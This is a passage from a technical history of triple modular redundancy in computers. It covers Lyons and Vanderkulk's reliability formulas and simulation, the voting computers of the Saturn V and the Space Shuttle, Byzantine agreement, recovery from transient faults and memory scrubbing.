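t = ½ ln(3/2) × MTF = 0.203 MTF

Here MTF is the mean time to failure of one copy of all the driven modules together. If it is 100 hours, three generators are better for missions of up to about 20 hours and a single generator is better for longer ones. The generator for the single wiring may also have a different failure rate, because it must drive three times as many modules. If f₃ is the failure rate of each of the three generators and f₄ that of the single one, the single generator is better when

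t > (MTF/2) ln[3f₃/(3f₃ − f₄)]

Adding three voters right after the generators protects the computer against a generator failure, but each copy of the computer now depends on a voter instead. This helps only if the voter is more reliable than the generator. In the table the two are equally reliable, so the voters make almost no difference.

Moving the voters to the inputs of the modules makes things worse if all voters are of the same kind. In practice, a voter that has to drive many modules needs more power, and so more circuitry, than a voter that drives one. Suppose that each module is as unreliable as its own voter. Voters at every input are then the better choice if the high-power voter is more likely to fail than the ordinary one by a factor of at least

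3 ln(1/R)/(1 − R²)

For R = 0.368 this factor is 3.47.

Lyons and Vanderkulk cautioned that designers seldom know these reliabilities precisely, and that the options are often nearly equal. In the table, the best and worst wiring differ by only half a percentage point. The formulas also account only for breakdowns, not for synchronization. *N-Modular Redundancy* notes that modules must run in step before their outputs can be compared. Three separate generators would have to be kept synchronized, a problem that a single generator avoids.

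### The simulation on the IBM 704

A real computer has many parts like the timing pulse generator, and formulas for a chain of equal modules cannot cover them all. Lyons and Vanderkulk therefore simulated complete designs with a Monte Carlo program, which estimates probabilities from many random trials. The program ran on an IBM 704, a large vacuum-tube computer.

The program started from a list of every module in the design and the modules that feed it. It distinguished trios whose outputs reach other trios only through voters, trios that drive other trios directly, and modules with no copies. It could use this list to work out whether the computer would still run with any given set of broken modules.

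Each trial began with every component working. The program then broke one component after another at random and checked the computer after each failure. The chance that the next failure fell in a given module was that module's share of the total failure rate, so large modules failed more often. The trial ended when the computer failed, and the program recorded how many component failures that took. Suppose the first failure hits one copy of an adder, the second one copy of a control circuit, and the third another copy of the adder. If voters separate these trios from the rest of the machine, the computer survives the first two failures but not the third, so the result is 3.

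The trials contain no clock. They only estimate Pₖ, the probability that the computer fails at exactly the k-th component failure. To bring in time, Lyons and Vanderkulk assumed that component failures arrive at random at a constant average rate. If x is the average number of failures by time t, the reliability at that time is

R(t) = Σₖ Pₖ × e⁻ˣ(1 + x + x²/2! + … + xᵏ⁻¹/(k − 1)!)

The factor after Pₖ is the probability that fewer than k components have failed. For example, a computer that always stopped at the fourth component failure would have a reliability of 0.65 when the average number of failures was three. One set of trials is enough for missions of any length, which mattered when computer time was scarce.

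Lyons and Vanderkulk ran the program on four designs, all with the same reliability before triplication:

| Design | Result |
|---|---|
| Realistic computer in which every module has three copies, but some trios drive others without voters | the starting point |
| The same computer, with a single module in place of every trio that has no voters behind it | worse |
| The same computer, with a single module only where the crossover formula favours one | better than either of the others |
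| Idealized computer of equal trios with voters everywhere | shows what triplication could do without the constraints of a real design |

The comparison between the three realistic designs is the most useful result. Removing redundancy everywhere it lacked voters made the computer less reliable, but removing it selectively made the computer more reliable with less equipment. A designer could not have predicted this from the number of copies alone. The idealized computer ignored the logic a real machine has to carry out, and Lyons and Vanderkulk thought engineers could rarely build anything like it.

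### How well the model matches real failures

The simulation was more realistic than the formulas, but it still assumed that any broken component disabled its whole module, and that losing two modules in a trio disabled the computer. Westinghouse's *Research on Failure Free Systems* (1964) describes a hardware test of such assumptions. The company's engineers built a laboratory model of part of a redundant system. A computer program randomly generated lists of components that might have failed after a given time in use, and the engineers introduced those failures into the laboratory model and checked whether it still did its job. The most common analytical model predicted more than twice as many system failures as occurred.

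One reason is that two wrong modules do not always agree. Suppose one copy of a module is stuck at 0 and another is stuck at 1. Their votes cancel, and the voter passes on the output of the third copy, which is right. Siewiorek (1975), in *Reliability Modeling of Compensating Module Failures in Majority Voted Redundancy*, called these compensating failures and proposed a model that accounts for them. For permanent faults of this kind, the figure of 0.95 for 67 modules is therefore probably too low.

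Abraham and Siewiorek (1974), in *An Algorithm for the Accurate Reliability Evaluation of Triple Modular Redundancy Networks*, studied circuits in which one output feeds several modules, or several outputs feed one. Even in simple circuits of this kind, the 1962 formulas could give a reliability that was too high or too low, with no indication of which. Their method divides the network into cells whose faults are independent of each other and calculates the reliability of each cell separately. The 1962 formulas are a good guide to how many modules to use, but less accurate for predicting the reliability of a particular machine.

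### Starting with every module in working order

All these figures also assume that nothing has failed before the mission begins. Suppose one of the 201 modules in the 67-module computer is already broken at launch. The computer still works normally because the voters mask the fault, but its probability of failing during the mission rises from 4.8 to 7.8 percent. With three undivided computers, an unnoticed failure before launch lowers the reliability much more, from 0.31 to 0.135, because both remaining computers must last the whole mission.

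An ordinary test of the outputs cannot reveal such a fault. Westinghouse recommended testing each of the three copies of the system separately, to see whether it could perform every function alone, much as one would test a computer without redundancy. A more elaborate procedure tested the voters with every possible combination of inputs. Lyons and Vanderkulk suggested modifying the voters to also show where a module disagreed with the other two. Technicians could then replace the faulty module while the computer kept running.

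## The Saturn V guidance computer and the Space Shuttle's voting computers

A triplicated computer steered the Saturn V, the rocket that sent the Apollo astronauts to the Moon. Its design began in 1961. IBM built the computer, called the Launch Vehicle Digital Computer, and NASA mounted it in a ring of equipment on top of the third stage. It calculated the rocket's position, velocity and best direction of thrust about every two seconds, and issued steering commands about 25 times a second. *Description and Performance of the Saturn Launch Vehicle's Navigation, Guidance, and Control* (Haeussermann, 1970) counts it among the first large-scale uses of redundancy in working hardware. According to *Design Methods for Fault-Tolerant Navigation Computers* (Avižienis, 1969), NASA wanted a 99 percent chance that the computer would run for 250 hours.

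### Seven modules in three copies

IBM divided the computer's logic into seven modules and built three copies of each. One module added and subtracted, for example, another multiplied and divided, and another decoded memory addresses. Voters took the majority of the three copies' outputs and passed it to the modules that needed it. Decher (1966), in *The Astrionics System of Saturn Launch Vehicles*, and Avižienis both give an average of about 13 voted outputs per module, while the design guide from the NASA Office of Logic Design gives ten. By these figures, the computer voted on about 70 to 90 signals in all.

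The computer could survive several failures as long as no two were in copies of the same module. It needed about 3.4 times as many components as a single-copy machine, close to the 3.2 times Lyons and Vanderkulk had calculated for 67 modules. IBM could use only seven modules because the parts had become far more reliable. Lyons and Vanderkulk started from a computer with a 37 percent chance of lasting 100 hours, while Haeussermann gives a single copy of the Saturn logic a 95.5 percent chance of lasting 250 hours.

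A comparison of computers by NASA (1963) lists only one oscillator for the Saturn V guidance computer, followed by triplicated timing circuits. The oscillator's pulses kept the three copies in step.

Circuits called disagreement detectors monitored the voters' inputs and produced a signal whenever the three inputs differed. The computer stored these signals and sent them to the ground. Before launch, technicians could use them to find a failure that the voters were masking and replace the faulty part. The design combined the signals of several detectors, which narrowed a fault down to between one and three replaceable subassemblies. Engineers could also power each of the three channels separately and run the computer on one channel alone.

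This redundancy does not help if all three channels receive the same wrong input, so IBM's programs checked the sensor readings before using them. Each of the rocket's accelerometers had two readouts. If the two agreed to within 0.1 metres per second on the change in velocity since the last cycle, the program used the first. If not, it used the one closer to the expected change. It then rejected any reading that showed no change while the engines were firing or was too far from the expected value, and substituted a figure from a stored acceleration profile. Haeussermann conceded that this procedure does not find the source of an error, but it keeps a grossly wrong reading out of the steering calculations.

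### A memory with two copies

The memory stored bits in small magnetic rings, and IBM used two copies of it instead of three. Each 28-bit word included two parity bits, one for each half, which recorded whether the number of 1s in that half was odd or even. If a single bit flipped, the count no longer matched the parity bit. The computer read both copies at the same time but used only one. When that copy failed the parity check, the computer switched to the other and used it to rewrite both, which repaired a transient error. It then stayed with the good copy until that one produced an error.

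Two copies of the memory are enough because the parity check shows which one is wrong. Haeussermann notes that a pair is, in theory, more reliable than a trio, since it fails only if both copies fail. If each copy fails with probability 0.01, the pair fails with probability 0.0001 and the trio with probability 0.000298. But a parity bit can check stored data and not calculations, because the parity of a sum can't be worked out from the parities of the two numbers. IBM therefore triplicated the logic and duplicated the memory.

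Parity also misses two flipped bits in the same half of a word, because they cancel out. Avižienis mentions additional circuits that monitored the electric currents driving the memory. The duplication halved the maximum storage from 32,768 words to 16,384.

### What the predicted reliability covered

IBM estimated from calculations and Monte Carlo simulations that the logic and memory together had a 99.6 percent chance of working for 250 hours. Real missions were much shorter. Decher writes that batteries and cooling water limited the operating life of the Saturn V's electronics to seven hours. For a six-hour mission, Haeussermann gives a reliability of 0.999966, or about one failure in 29,000 missions.

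Avižienis gives a separate reliability figure of 0.9992 for the triplicated logic over 250 hours, compared with 0.973 without redundancy. If the predictions for the logic and the whole computer rest on similar failure rates, the logic accounts for only about a fifth of the computer's remaining risk. The 1962 formula for seven equal modules with perfect voters would give 0.9997. The simulated risk of failure is about two and a half times what that formula implies, which unequal modules and imperfect voters could easily explain.

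The computer also depended on a separate box, the data adapter, for all its input and output. This box had triplicated logic too, but Decher lists its reliability as only 0.99 over 250 hours. If the computer and adapter fail independently, their combined reliability is about 0.986.

Haeussermann presents results from five Saturn V flights, including Apollo 11, and concludes that the guidance system performed well even under extreme disturbances. These flights are weak evidence for triplication itself, because five six-hour missions total only 30 hours. By IBM's predictions, a computer with no redundancy in its logic had a better than 99 percent chance of completing all five.

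### The dispute over the Apollo spacecraft's computer

The spacecraft on top of the rocket had its own computer, the Apollo Guidance Computer, designed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and manufactured by Raytheon. It had a single channel and a mean time between failures of about 1,500 hours. In 1963 NASA's Office of Systems recommended that the agency consider replacing it with the Saturn computer. MIT had set a reliability goal of 0.9987 for the spacecraft's computer, and NASA's comparison that July assumed a 190-hour mission.

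MIT did not expect one computer to reach that goal without spare parts. The astronauts would carry a spare for each of its three trays of electronics and swap in the spares until the fault disappeared. They could then exchange individual modules within a tray. The table shows the results for a computer that runs throughout the mission.

| Arrangement | Probability of lasting 190 hours |
|---|---|
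| MIT's computer without spares | 0.8837 |
| MIT's computer with spare trays | about 0.9955 |
| MIT's computer with spare trays and exchange of modules | 0.99989 |
| Triplicated Saturn computer | 0.9941 |

(The figure for spare trays appears in the comparison as 0.955, which must have lost a digit, since even one complete spare computer would give 0.993.)

Only exchanging modules meets the goal. If the astronauts kept the computer on standby for all but 30 hours, the triplicated machine would reach 0.9991 and MIT's computer with spare trays 0.9998, both good enough. These figures favour the spares somewhat because the calculation ignored repair time and assumed that every spare worked.

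Weight and volume did not decide the choice between the two computers. MIT's computer weighed 129 pounds with its spares, and three estimates for the triplicated computer ranged from 113 to 133 pounds. However, the triplicated computer used 300 watts, compared with 100 for MIT's, so a mission with the computer always on would need 30 more pounds of reactants to generate electricity.

The best argument for the Saturn computer was that it kept working during a fault. Tracing a fault in MIT's computer to a single module could take up to an hour and a half, although swapping trays was quicker. Transient faults, which the table does not include, made the difference larger. NASA's comparison estimated that they were five to ten times as frequent as permanent failures. At that rate, MIT's computer would have suffered about one per mission on average. The Saturn computer's triplicated logic would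 have masked such a fault, while replacing a tray could not correct a wrong value that had already entered a calculation.

IBM's *Apollo Study Report* (1963) proposed the Saturn computer as a backup for the Apollo programme. The report predicted that the computer would have a reliability of 0.9953 over a 336-hour mission, during most of which it would be on standby. It also listed the savings from sharing parts, production lines, test equipment and software between the rocket and the spacecraft.

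MIT's engineers were unconvinced. In *Problems with IBM Approach*, Hall (1963) objected that many of IBM's components had little or no operating history, so the failure rates used in the prediction were probably too optimistic. A transient could also erase part of the memory, which the crew could not reload in flight. Triplication masks errors in the logic, but one such disturbance might still disable the whole computer. MIT's computer kept its programs in permanent wiring, which a transient could not change.

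Hall's objection about the countdown applies to triplication in general. Three copies contain three times as many parts that can break, and IBM itself gave a mean time between failures of 650 hours, counting failures that the voters would mask. If the computer ran throughout 14 days of tests on the launch pad, the chance of at least one failure would be about 40 percent. NASA would then have to fly with a broken module or take out the computer, which meant opening the cooling system. Hall also doubted IBM's figures for size and weight, remarking that a computer of that size and weight would float. He cited an MIT estimate that IBM's computer would run five times slower than MIT's own computer.

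According to memos collected in the NASA Office of Logic Design's *AGC*, NASA was still discussing a modified Saturn computer for the spacecraft in spring 1964, but it kept MIT's computer. That August, Joseph Shea, who managed the Apollo spacecraft programme, wrote that one single-channel computer could meet the reliability requirement. Apollo Guidance Computer Activities' *Introduction to the Apollo Guidance Computer* reports that Raytheon built about 75 of MIT's computers between 1963 and 1969.

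The decision was reasonable for a crew that could make repairs and a computer that could spend most of the trip on standby, but neither condition holds during a rocket launch. Both computers therefore flew on the same vehicle, and Decher notes that the spacecraft's guidance system could take over steering the upper stages if the rocket's own system failed. The triplicated computer thus had a backup of a completely different design.

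### Whole computers in the Space Shuttle

The Space Shuttle needed computers for almost everything, including moving its control surfaces, and it could not wait for a repair during launch or landing. NASA chose to copy whole computers instead of modules. Sklaroff explained in *Redundancy Management Technique for Space Shuttle Computers* (1976) that the Shuttle had to use standard computers already on the market. IBM's AP-101, a relative of computers in military aircraft, had no internal voters. Adding them would have required a special design, an expense NASA avoided by comparing the outputs of complete computers.

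Separate computers can also be placed in different parts of the spacecraft, which makes them less likely to fail together. Tomayko (1988), in *Computers in Spaceflight*, points out that an explosion like the one on Apollo 13 could destroy enough of a single triplicated computer to stop it.

| | Saturn V | Space Shuttle |
|---|---|---|
| What NASA copied | seven modules of one computer, three times each | a complete computer, four times |
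| Where the vote took place | between the modules | at the actuators that moved the control surfaces |
| Source of timing | one oscillator | a separate oscillator in each computer |
| What one broken part disabled | one copy of one module | one complete computer |
| How the crew or ground found a fault | disagreement detectors | computers compared summaries of their outputs |

Voting between whole computers wastes more working equipment when a part breaks, so NASA compensated by adding a fourth computer. It had originally wanted the system to operate normally after two failures and return the Shuttle safely after a third, which would have required five computers. To save money and time, it settled for normal operation after one failure and a safe return after two. Tomayko cites projections that, in aircraft with electronic flight controls, failures of a three-computer system would destroy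 an aircraft three times in a million flights, compared with four times in a billion for a four-computer system.

### Keeping four computers in step

The Shuttle's designers first thought the computers could run separately and compare answers from time to time. But the computers soon got out of sync, because no two oscillators run at exactly the same speed. A computer that reads a sensor slightly later than the others may get a slightly different value, and its commands then begin to diverge from theirs even though nothing has broken.

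Finding a solution took several years. At each input, each output and each change from one program to another, every computer sends a three-bit code to the others and waits up to four milliseconds for theirs. For instance, one code means that an input or output finished without error, and another means that it finished with an error. If a computer sends the wrong code or none in time, the others treat it as failed and ignore its messages from then on.

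The computers must also start from the same data. The Shuttle had several copies of its important sensors, each on a separate data line. A different computer requested the reading from each copy, but all four computers received every reply.

NASA tested the principle on an F-8 fighter with three AP-101 computers, and the aircraft kept flying safely through several computer failures. On the Shuttle's first free-flight landing test, one computer failed just as the orbiter Enterprise separated from its carrier aircraft, but Enterprise landed successfully.

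### A vote taken by hydraulics

The final vote took place in the actuators that moved the control surfaces. Each actuator had four channels, and each channel received its commands from a different computer. The four channels pushed on the same mechanism, so three correct ones overpowered a wrong one. If the pressure in one channel differed from the others by too much for too long, the actuator bypassed that channel.

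The Shuttle had no single electronic voter behind its four computers. This solved a problem from von Neumann's lectures, where the last voter limits the reliability of everything before it. The design also gave the computers time to respond to a failure, since a failed computer could keep sending wrong commands without affecting the flight.

The computers meanwhile identified the failed one by a separate vote. Each added up its critical commands into a short summary and sent it to the others. According to Tomayko, they exchanged these summaries 6.25 times a second and counted three mismatches in a row as a failure, so detection took about half a second. Sklaroff had earlier given the number of mismatches as two. Each computer then voted against the one that disagreed. After two votes, dedicated circuitry marked that computer as failed and alerted the crew. Sklaroff estimated that the comparison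 used less than 0.2 percent of a computer's processing capacity.

Once only two computers remained, a mismatch no longer showed which of them was wrong. Two actuator channels with different commands would simply push against each other until the crew reset one. Each computer therefore had to test itself. Built-in test circuits, a timer and a short test program found 88.7 percent of critical faults in the processor. Sklaroff calculated that the effort pays only if self-tests find more than half of all failures. At exactly half, two computers are no safer than one, and with perfect tests the risk of losing the whole set is 5.5 times lower than at half. (Sklaroff also planned for restoring a computer after a transient fault, which the crew would attempt only in quiet stretches of orbit.)

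### Errors that every copy shares

All four computers ran the same software, so a software error would produce four matching summaries and send the actuators four identical wrong commands. Synchronization made this more certain because it made the computers reach the faulty instruction together with the same data.

Software errors were a real danger. A few days before the seventh Shuttle flight in June 1983, an IBM employee found an error in the latest version of the compiler, the program that translated the flight software into machine instructions. Programmers had already used it on more than 200 parts of the software, all of which had to be checked before launch. By then the crew's documents also included over 200 pages of known discrepancies in the software. NASA had accepted these because they posed no immediate danger, but the software still contained errors after extensive testing.

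NASA's answer was a fifth computer with separately written software. IBM had written the main software, so Rockwell, the company that built the Shuttle, wrote the backup under a different NASA directorate. The backup had only the functions needed to reach orbit, abort a launch in certain ways, or land. IBM's operating system let urgent tasks interrupt less urgent ones, whereas Rockwell's gave each task a fixed slice of time. An astronaut could switch to the backup by pressing a button on the hand controller.

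The designers deliberately left the switch to the crew. They also had the crew turn off a failed computer, because with automatic shutdown a shared software error might have turned off all four.

The backup had to follow the main computers' data to be ready at any moment, so IBM had to change its own system to run on a more regular schedule. John Garman, who helped lead NASA's software work, thought that adding the backup probably did "more damage to the system as a whole". He believed that the programmers of the main software felt less pressure once the crew's survival no longer depended on them alone. His warning is fair, but it doesn't outweigh the main argument for the backup, which is that a fifth copy of IBM's software would have offered no protection against an error in that software.

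Separate software removes only one shared cause of failure. The fifth computer was also an AP-101, so a design flaw in the processor could have affected all five. Physical damage and electrical interference can also spread between copies. Avižienis warns that a triplicated machine like the Saturn computer does not mask a fault that reaches two channels through a voter or any other connection. The Saturn V was better protected against shared faults because its spacecraft carried an unrelated computer. So was the Apollo lunar module, which had a simpler computer of a different type that could return the astronauts to orbit if the main one failed.

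### Why agreement takes four computers

A second weakness of identical copies is that they can disagree even when all of them are working correctly, because they received different inputs. For example, a damaged transmitter may produce a voltage halfway between the levels for 0 and 1, which one computer reads as 0 and another as 1. A faulty computer that passes on a sensor reading may also send different values to different recipients.

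Marshall Pease, Robert Shostak and Leslie Lamport proved in 1980 that three computers cannot always resolve such a conflict if one may be faulty in an arbitrary way, and that doing so takes four. Engineers often call this kind of fault "Byzantine", after a later paper that presented the problem as a story about Byzantine generals.

Suppose that computer A reads a sensor and sends the value, 0 or 1, to computers B and C. There are two requirements. All healthy computers must use the same value, and if A is healthy, it must be the value that A sent. B and C may also tell each other what they received from A. Now consider three cases:

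| Faulty computer | A sends to B | A sends to C | C passes on to B | B passes on to C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

When C is faulty, B receives a 1 from A and a 0 from C, and must use the 1 because A is healthy. When B is faulty, C receives a 0 from A and a 1 from B, and must use the 0 for the same reason.

When A is faulty, B again receives a 1 from A and a 0 from C. B cannot distinguish this case from the one in which C is faulty, so it uses 1. C receives a 0 from A and a 1 from B, as it does when B is faulty, so it uses 0. The two healthy computers now use different values, and no rule for choosing between the messages can prevent this. More rounds of messages do not help, because a faulty computer can keep sending whatever makes the cases look alike.

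A fourth computer, D, breaks the tie. A sends its value to B, C and D, which pass it on to each other, and each takes the majority of the three values it then has. If A is faulty, the other three work correctly and pass on exactly what they received, so they all end up with the same set of values and the same majority. If D is faulty, B and C each receive the correct value twice, from A and from each other, which outvotes whatever D sends. In general, tolerating f faulty computers requires 3f + 1 computers. Three computers can tolerate one fault only under stronger assumptions, for example if every message carries a signature that a faulty computer cannot forge.

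This does not contradict the ordinary formula for triple modular redundancy, which takes a common input for granted.

NASA gave the Shuttle four computers so that it would remain safe after two failures, a decision made before the 1980 proof. Four computers are also not enough unless they exchange the values they received. The Shuttle's computers reported input errors to each other, but if one misread a value without detecting an error, the difference would show up only later, in its commands. The other three would then outvote it, and the Shuttle would lose a healthy computer. If a bad signal split the four computers into two pairs, however, neither pair would have a majority at the actuators.

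## Recovery from transient faults: the National Bureau of Standards' three-microcomputer system

A voter masks a transient fault but does not correct the wrong value that the fault leaves in a register or memory cell. Until something corrects that value, the affected computer keeps being outvoted even though its hardware is sound, and a fault in a second computer can make the whole system fail.

On the Space Shuttle, the crew had to restore a computer after a transient fault, and did so during quiet periods in orbit. *Recovery from Soft Errors in Triplicated Computer Systems Operating in Lock-Step* (Koenig and Holt, 1979) describes a triplicated computer that restored itself. Koenig and Holt built it at the National Bureau of Standards, the US government's measurement laboratory.

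### Errors that outlast their cause

Earlier work on triplication mostly assumed that the effect of a transient disappears with the transient. This is true of a logic gate, whose output depends only on its present inputs, but a microprocessor is a sequential machine, whose output also depends on what it has stored. For example, three counters might each add 1 at every clock pulse and send their counts to a voter. If a disturbance makes one counter skip a pulse, it stays one behind permanently. If another counter later skips a pulse too, the two slow counters match and outvote the correct one.

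Wakerly proved in 1975 that a triplicated system can tolerate one transient after another if, and only if, it regularly receives a synchronizing sequence during normal operation. A synchronizing sequence is a series of inputs that brings a module to the same known state from any starting state. For the counters, a reset to zero is enough. Designers had neglected resynchronization because they used to vote at such a low level that the problem didn't arise. They could not put voters inside a microprocessor, because the whole processor is on one chip.

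Lecture slides by Malaiya (2020) list three remedies: copying the state of a healthy module, re-initializing all modules at regular intervals, and waiting until the program happens to overwrite the bad data. Koenig and Holt chose copying. Waiting takes no extra work, but it never repairs data that a program reads and doesn't rewrite.

### Three microcomputers on one clock

The Defense Nuclear Agency sponsored the work for an application that required a mean time between failures of five years. Koenig and Holt used three commercial single-board microcomputers, each with an 8-bit 6800 processor, 2,048 bytes of working memory and 256 bytes of permanent memory for the program. They disabled the oscillator on each board and drove all three from a single 1 MHz crystal. They also replaced the boards' separate start-up circuits with a common one, because the three had to start on the same clock cycle.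 The processors then ran in lockstep, executing the same instruction in the same microsecond. The system used no mechanical memory such as disks, so its outputs could be compared in every clock period.

The comparator used sift-out redundancy, a method de Sousa and Mathur had proposed in 1978. On each line of the data bus, it compared each computer's output with the other two. If one output differed from both, the comparator replaced it with 0. The final output was the logical "or" of the three resulting values. For example, if the correct value was 0 and computer 1 put out a 1, the comparator changed that 1 to 0, so the final output was 0. If the correct value was 1 and computer 1 put out a 0, the other two computers supplied the 1.

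Unlike a basic voter, this circuit also set an error flag that recorded which computer had disagreed. That computer's line stayed disconnected until a program cleared the flag, and in the meantime the system could not resolve a mismatch between the other two computers.

To save hardware, Koenig and Holt compared only the lowest of the eight data lines. It changes most often from one cycle to the next, so it is the most likely to differ when the computers fall out of step. An error on the other seven lines would have gone unnoticed unless it eventually affected the lowest one.

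### Restarting and copying the memory

Suppose a disturbance corrupts a byte in computer 1. Recovery takes five steps:

1. The comparator notices the mismatch, disconnects computer 1 and sets its error flag. Computers 2 and 3 continue to supply the output.
2. At the end of each round of its task, the program checks the flags. If one is set, it triggers a common reset, which halts all three processors and restarts them at the same address. Even a processor that had jumped to the wrong part of its program is now back in step.
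3. The reset does not clear the flags, so the restarted programs can read which computer failed.
4. Computer 2 sends the contents of the memory block to computer 1, byte by byte. Computer 3 meanwhile runs instructions whose only purpose is to take the same number of clock cycles.
5. All three finish on the same cycle, clear the flags and return to their task.

The common clock simplified the copying because computer 2 could write each byte shortly before computer 1 read it, without either signaling that it was ready. When the programs started without an error, they ran a dummy routine to keep every path the same length.

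During the copying, the three programs differ, so the comparator flags all of them and offers no protection. If two computers are already in error when recovery starts, the program treats the one with the lower number as faulty and may copy bad data. Koenig and Holt regarded this case as unrecoverable.

Copying from a single computer can also spread an error. If computer 2 holds a wrong byte that the program hasn't used since the error, the copy puts that byte into computer 1, and two of the three memories then hold the same wrong byte. Voting on each byte before writing it would prevent this.

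### Sixty days of operation

As a test, the computers displayed 128 bytes of memory on a screen. The bytes held the numbers from 0 to 127, which made a wrong one easy to spot. The program loaded these numbers only when an operator pressed a button, so it could not overwrite an error by generating them again.

The first errors came from weak memory chips and electrical noise in the wiring. After Koenig and Holt dealt with both, errors became so rare that they had to cause some deliberately to demonstrate the recovery. They briefly connected a data or address line to ground, or produced an electric arc a few centimetres long near the computers.

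In just over 60 days of running, the final version had three failures. One affected only the format of the display. Another left computer 1 halted until it was manually reset. The third was a soft error from which the system recovered automatically.

These results show that the recovery worked on ordinary commercial hardware, but they are weak evidence about whether the system could meet the five-year requirement. Koenig and Holt did not try to measure how much triplication improved the time between failures, and 60 days is only about 3 percent of five years. If the halted computer counts as a system failure, the result is not encouraging, because a system that fails on average once in five years has only a 3 percent chance of failing within a given 60 days. A power failure would also have required an operator, since it left random data in all three memories.

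### Wakerly's design with nine voters

Koenig and Holt's system began recovery only after a mismatch. An error in a part of memory that the program never reads causes no mismatch, so it can remain until a second error occurs. *The design of periodically self restoring redundant systems* (1982), a dissertation from Virginia Polytechnic Institute, instead proposed restoring the whole system at regular intervals, before errors build up. Wakerly had already designed a triplicated microcomputer that worked this way.

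Triplication required many voters. An Intel 8080 system had 41 lines that a designer might want to vote on, and one chip could hold three voters. Protecting three processors with triplicated voters on every line would have taken 41 chips. Wakerly measured the benefit by how long a system could run before its reliability fell to 0.95. With perfect voters, triplication multiplies this time by 2.84. If the voters in front of each module fail as often as the module, the factor is only 1.42, and if they fail twice as often, a single computer lasts longer than the triplicated system.

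Wakerly proved that nine voters per processor are the minimum for resynchronization in this arrangement. Eight are on the data lines from memory to the processor, and one is on the reset line. If a transient fault corrupts a register, the processor recovers the right value the next time it loads that register from memory, because the voters correct the data on its way to the processor. The processor can then write correct data back to its own memory.

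A transient can also send a processor to the wrong part of its program, where it may never load the right data. In Wakerly's design, the software therefore requests a reset at regular intervals. Because the reset line has a voter, the two healthy processors can force a stray one to restart. After the reset, each processor reloads its registers from memory, then reads every word of memory through the voters and writes it back. In Koenig and Holt's system, any single computer, even a faulty one, could trigger the reset.

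Wakerly calculated the reliability of two examples, assuming that permanent failures occur at constant rates of 10⁻⁵ per hour for a processor, 10⁻⁶ for a memory chip and 10⁻⁷ for a voter.

| Computer | Time until reliability falls to 0.95, single | The same, triplicated with nine voters per processor | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kilobyte of memory (8 chips) | about 2,700 hours | about 8,600 hours | 3.2 times |
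| 8 kilobytes of memory (64 chips and 8 driver chips) | about 650 hours | about 2,600 hours | 4 times |

The gains exceed 2.84 because each memory chip stores only one bit of a word, so two broken chips in different copies do harm only if they hold the same bit of the same words. Three complete computers of the larger type, with voters only at their outputs, would last about 1,700 hours.

The threefold gain applies only to missions that require a final reliability of 0.95. At 0.90, the gain is at most about 2.1, even with perfect voters. As with the 1962 design, a system of three whole computers has a shorter mean time to failure than a single computer. This calculation excludes transient faults, for which the benefit of Wakerly's design comes from the periodic reset.

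### Both methods on a modern chip

*Trikarenos* (Rogenmoser and Benini, 2023) presents a processor chip for small satellites that recovers from mismatches and regularly repairs its memory. Three processor cores run in lockstep, with at least 20 micrometres of empty space around each so that one particle cannot hit the same part of two cores. When their outputs differ, the voter passes on the majority, and a routine saves the state of the cores to memory, resets them and loads the state back. Because the data pass through the voters on the way to memory, the cores restart from a majority of the three, which avoids the danger of copying from one computer. The routine takes about 600 clock cycles, or 4.8 microseconds at the speed used in later radiation tests.

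In those tests, reported in *Trikarenos*, Rogenmoser, Wiese and colleagues (2024) exposed the chip to an intense beam of neutrons with energies like those of atmospheric neutrons at ground level. The cores recovered 13 times and the chip never crashed. In a proton beam, the cores recovered 11 times and the chip crashed once because of a fault in its unprotected debugging circuitry. Thirteen events are too few to show how much lockstep helps. Three cores are also a larger target than one, and the neutron data show only that the improvement over a single core is at least 1.12 times.

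Rogenmoser and colleagues simulated 100,000 runs and flipped one randomly chosen register bit in each. None of the 34,524 flips in the cores caused a wrong result or a crash. About 34 percent triggered a recovery, but another 44 percent left a wrong value somewhere in the chip that had not affected the result by the end of the run. A routine that waits for a mismatch does not remove such errors, so Rogenmoser and colleagues suggest that programmers also run it periodically, which is the condition that Wakerly had proved.

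### How much scrubbing gains

Reading memory through the voters and writing it back, as in Wakerly's reset routine, is scrubbing. Its benefit is easy to calculate. Let λ be the rate at which a stored bit flips, and H the length of the mission. If λH is small, each copy of a bit is wrong at the end of the mission with probability of about λH. By the formula 3p² − 2p³, whose second term is negligible here, the expected number of errors per triplicated bit that the vote can't correct is about

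3λ²H²

Now suppose that the system scrubs its memory at intervals of length T. Two flips do harm only if they happen in the same interval, which has a probability of about 3λ²T². There are H/T intervals, so the total is

3λ²T² × H/T = 3λ²TH

Scrubbing reduces the number of uncorrectable errors by a factor of H/T, which is simply the number of intervals in the mission.

Take 10⁸ triplicated bits, a flip rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour and a mission of five years, or 43,800 hours. Without scrubbing, the expected number of doubly corrupted bits is

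10⁸ × 3 × (10⁻⁹)² × 43,800² ≈ 0.58

With hourly scrubbing it is

10⁸ × 3 × (10⁻⁹)² × 1 × 43,800 ≈ 0.000013

| Scrubbing interval | Expected number of uncorrectable bits in five years |
|---|---|
| never | 0.58 |
| one year | 0.12 |
| 30 days | 0.0095 |
| one day | 0.00032 |
| one hour | 0.000013 |

A single copy of the same data would have about 4,400 wrong bits by the end of the mission. Voting among three copies, even without scrubbing, reduces the expected number to 0.58, which still means a 44 percent chance of at least one error. Hourly scrubbing lowers that chance to about one in 76,000 and requires the system to check only about 28,000 triplicated bits per second. But if two copies of a bit flip between scrubs, the next scrub writes the wrong value into the third copy and removes any sign that the copies differed.

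The flip rate in this example is high, about a thousand times the rate that Wang and Agrawal give for on-chip memory. The neutron tests of Rogenmoser and colleagues imply a rate of about 2 × 10⁻¹³ per bit per hour for their chip at ground level in New York. Because uncorrectable errors depend on λ², 10⁸ triplicated bits at that rate would collect about 3 × 10⁻⁸ of them in five years without scrubbing, so triplicated memory on the ground hardly needs scrubbing. In strong radiation, the scrubbing interval can matter a great deal. *STRV* (2023) describes a processor for high-energy physics that feeds the voted value back into each triplicated storage element whenever no new data arrive, so a wrong bit normally lasts no longer than a clock cycle.

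Radiation in space also varies over time. *Space environments variability and its impact on total dose* (2014) shows that, with scrubbing, the number of uncorrectable errors depends on the squared particle flux, summed over the mission. If the same number of particles arrives in a tenth of the time, there are ten times as many uncorrectable errors. Without scrubbing, only the total number of particles matters. A designer who sets the scrubbing interval from the average flux will therefore underestimate the risk.

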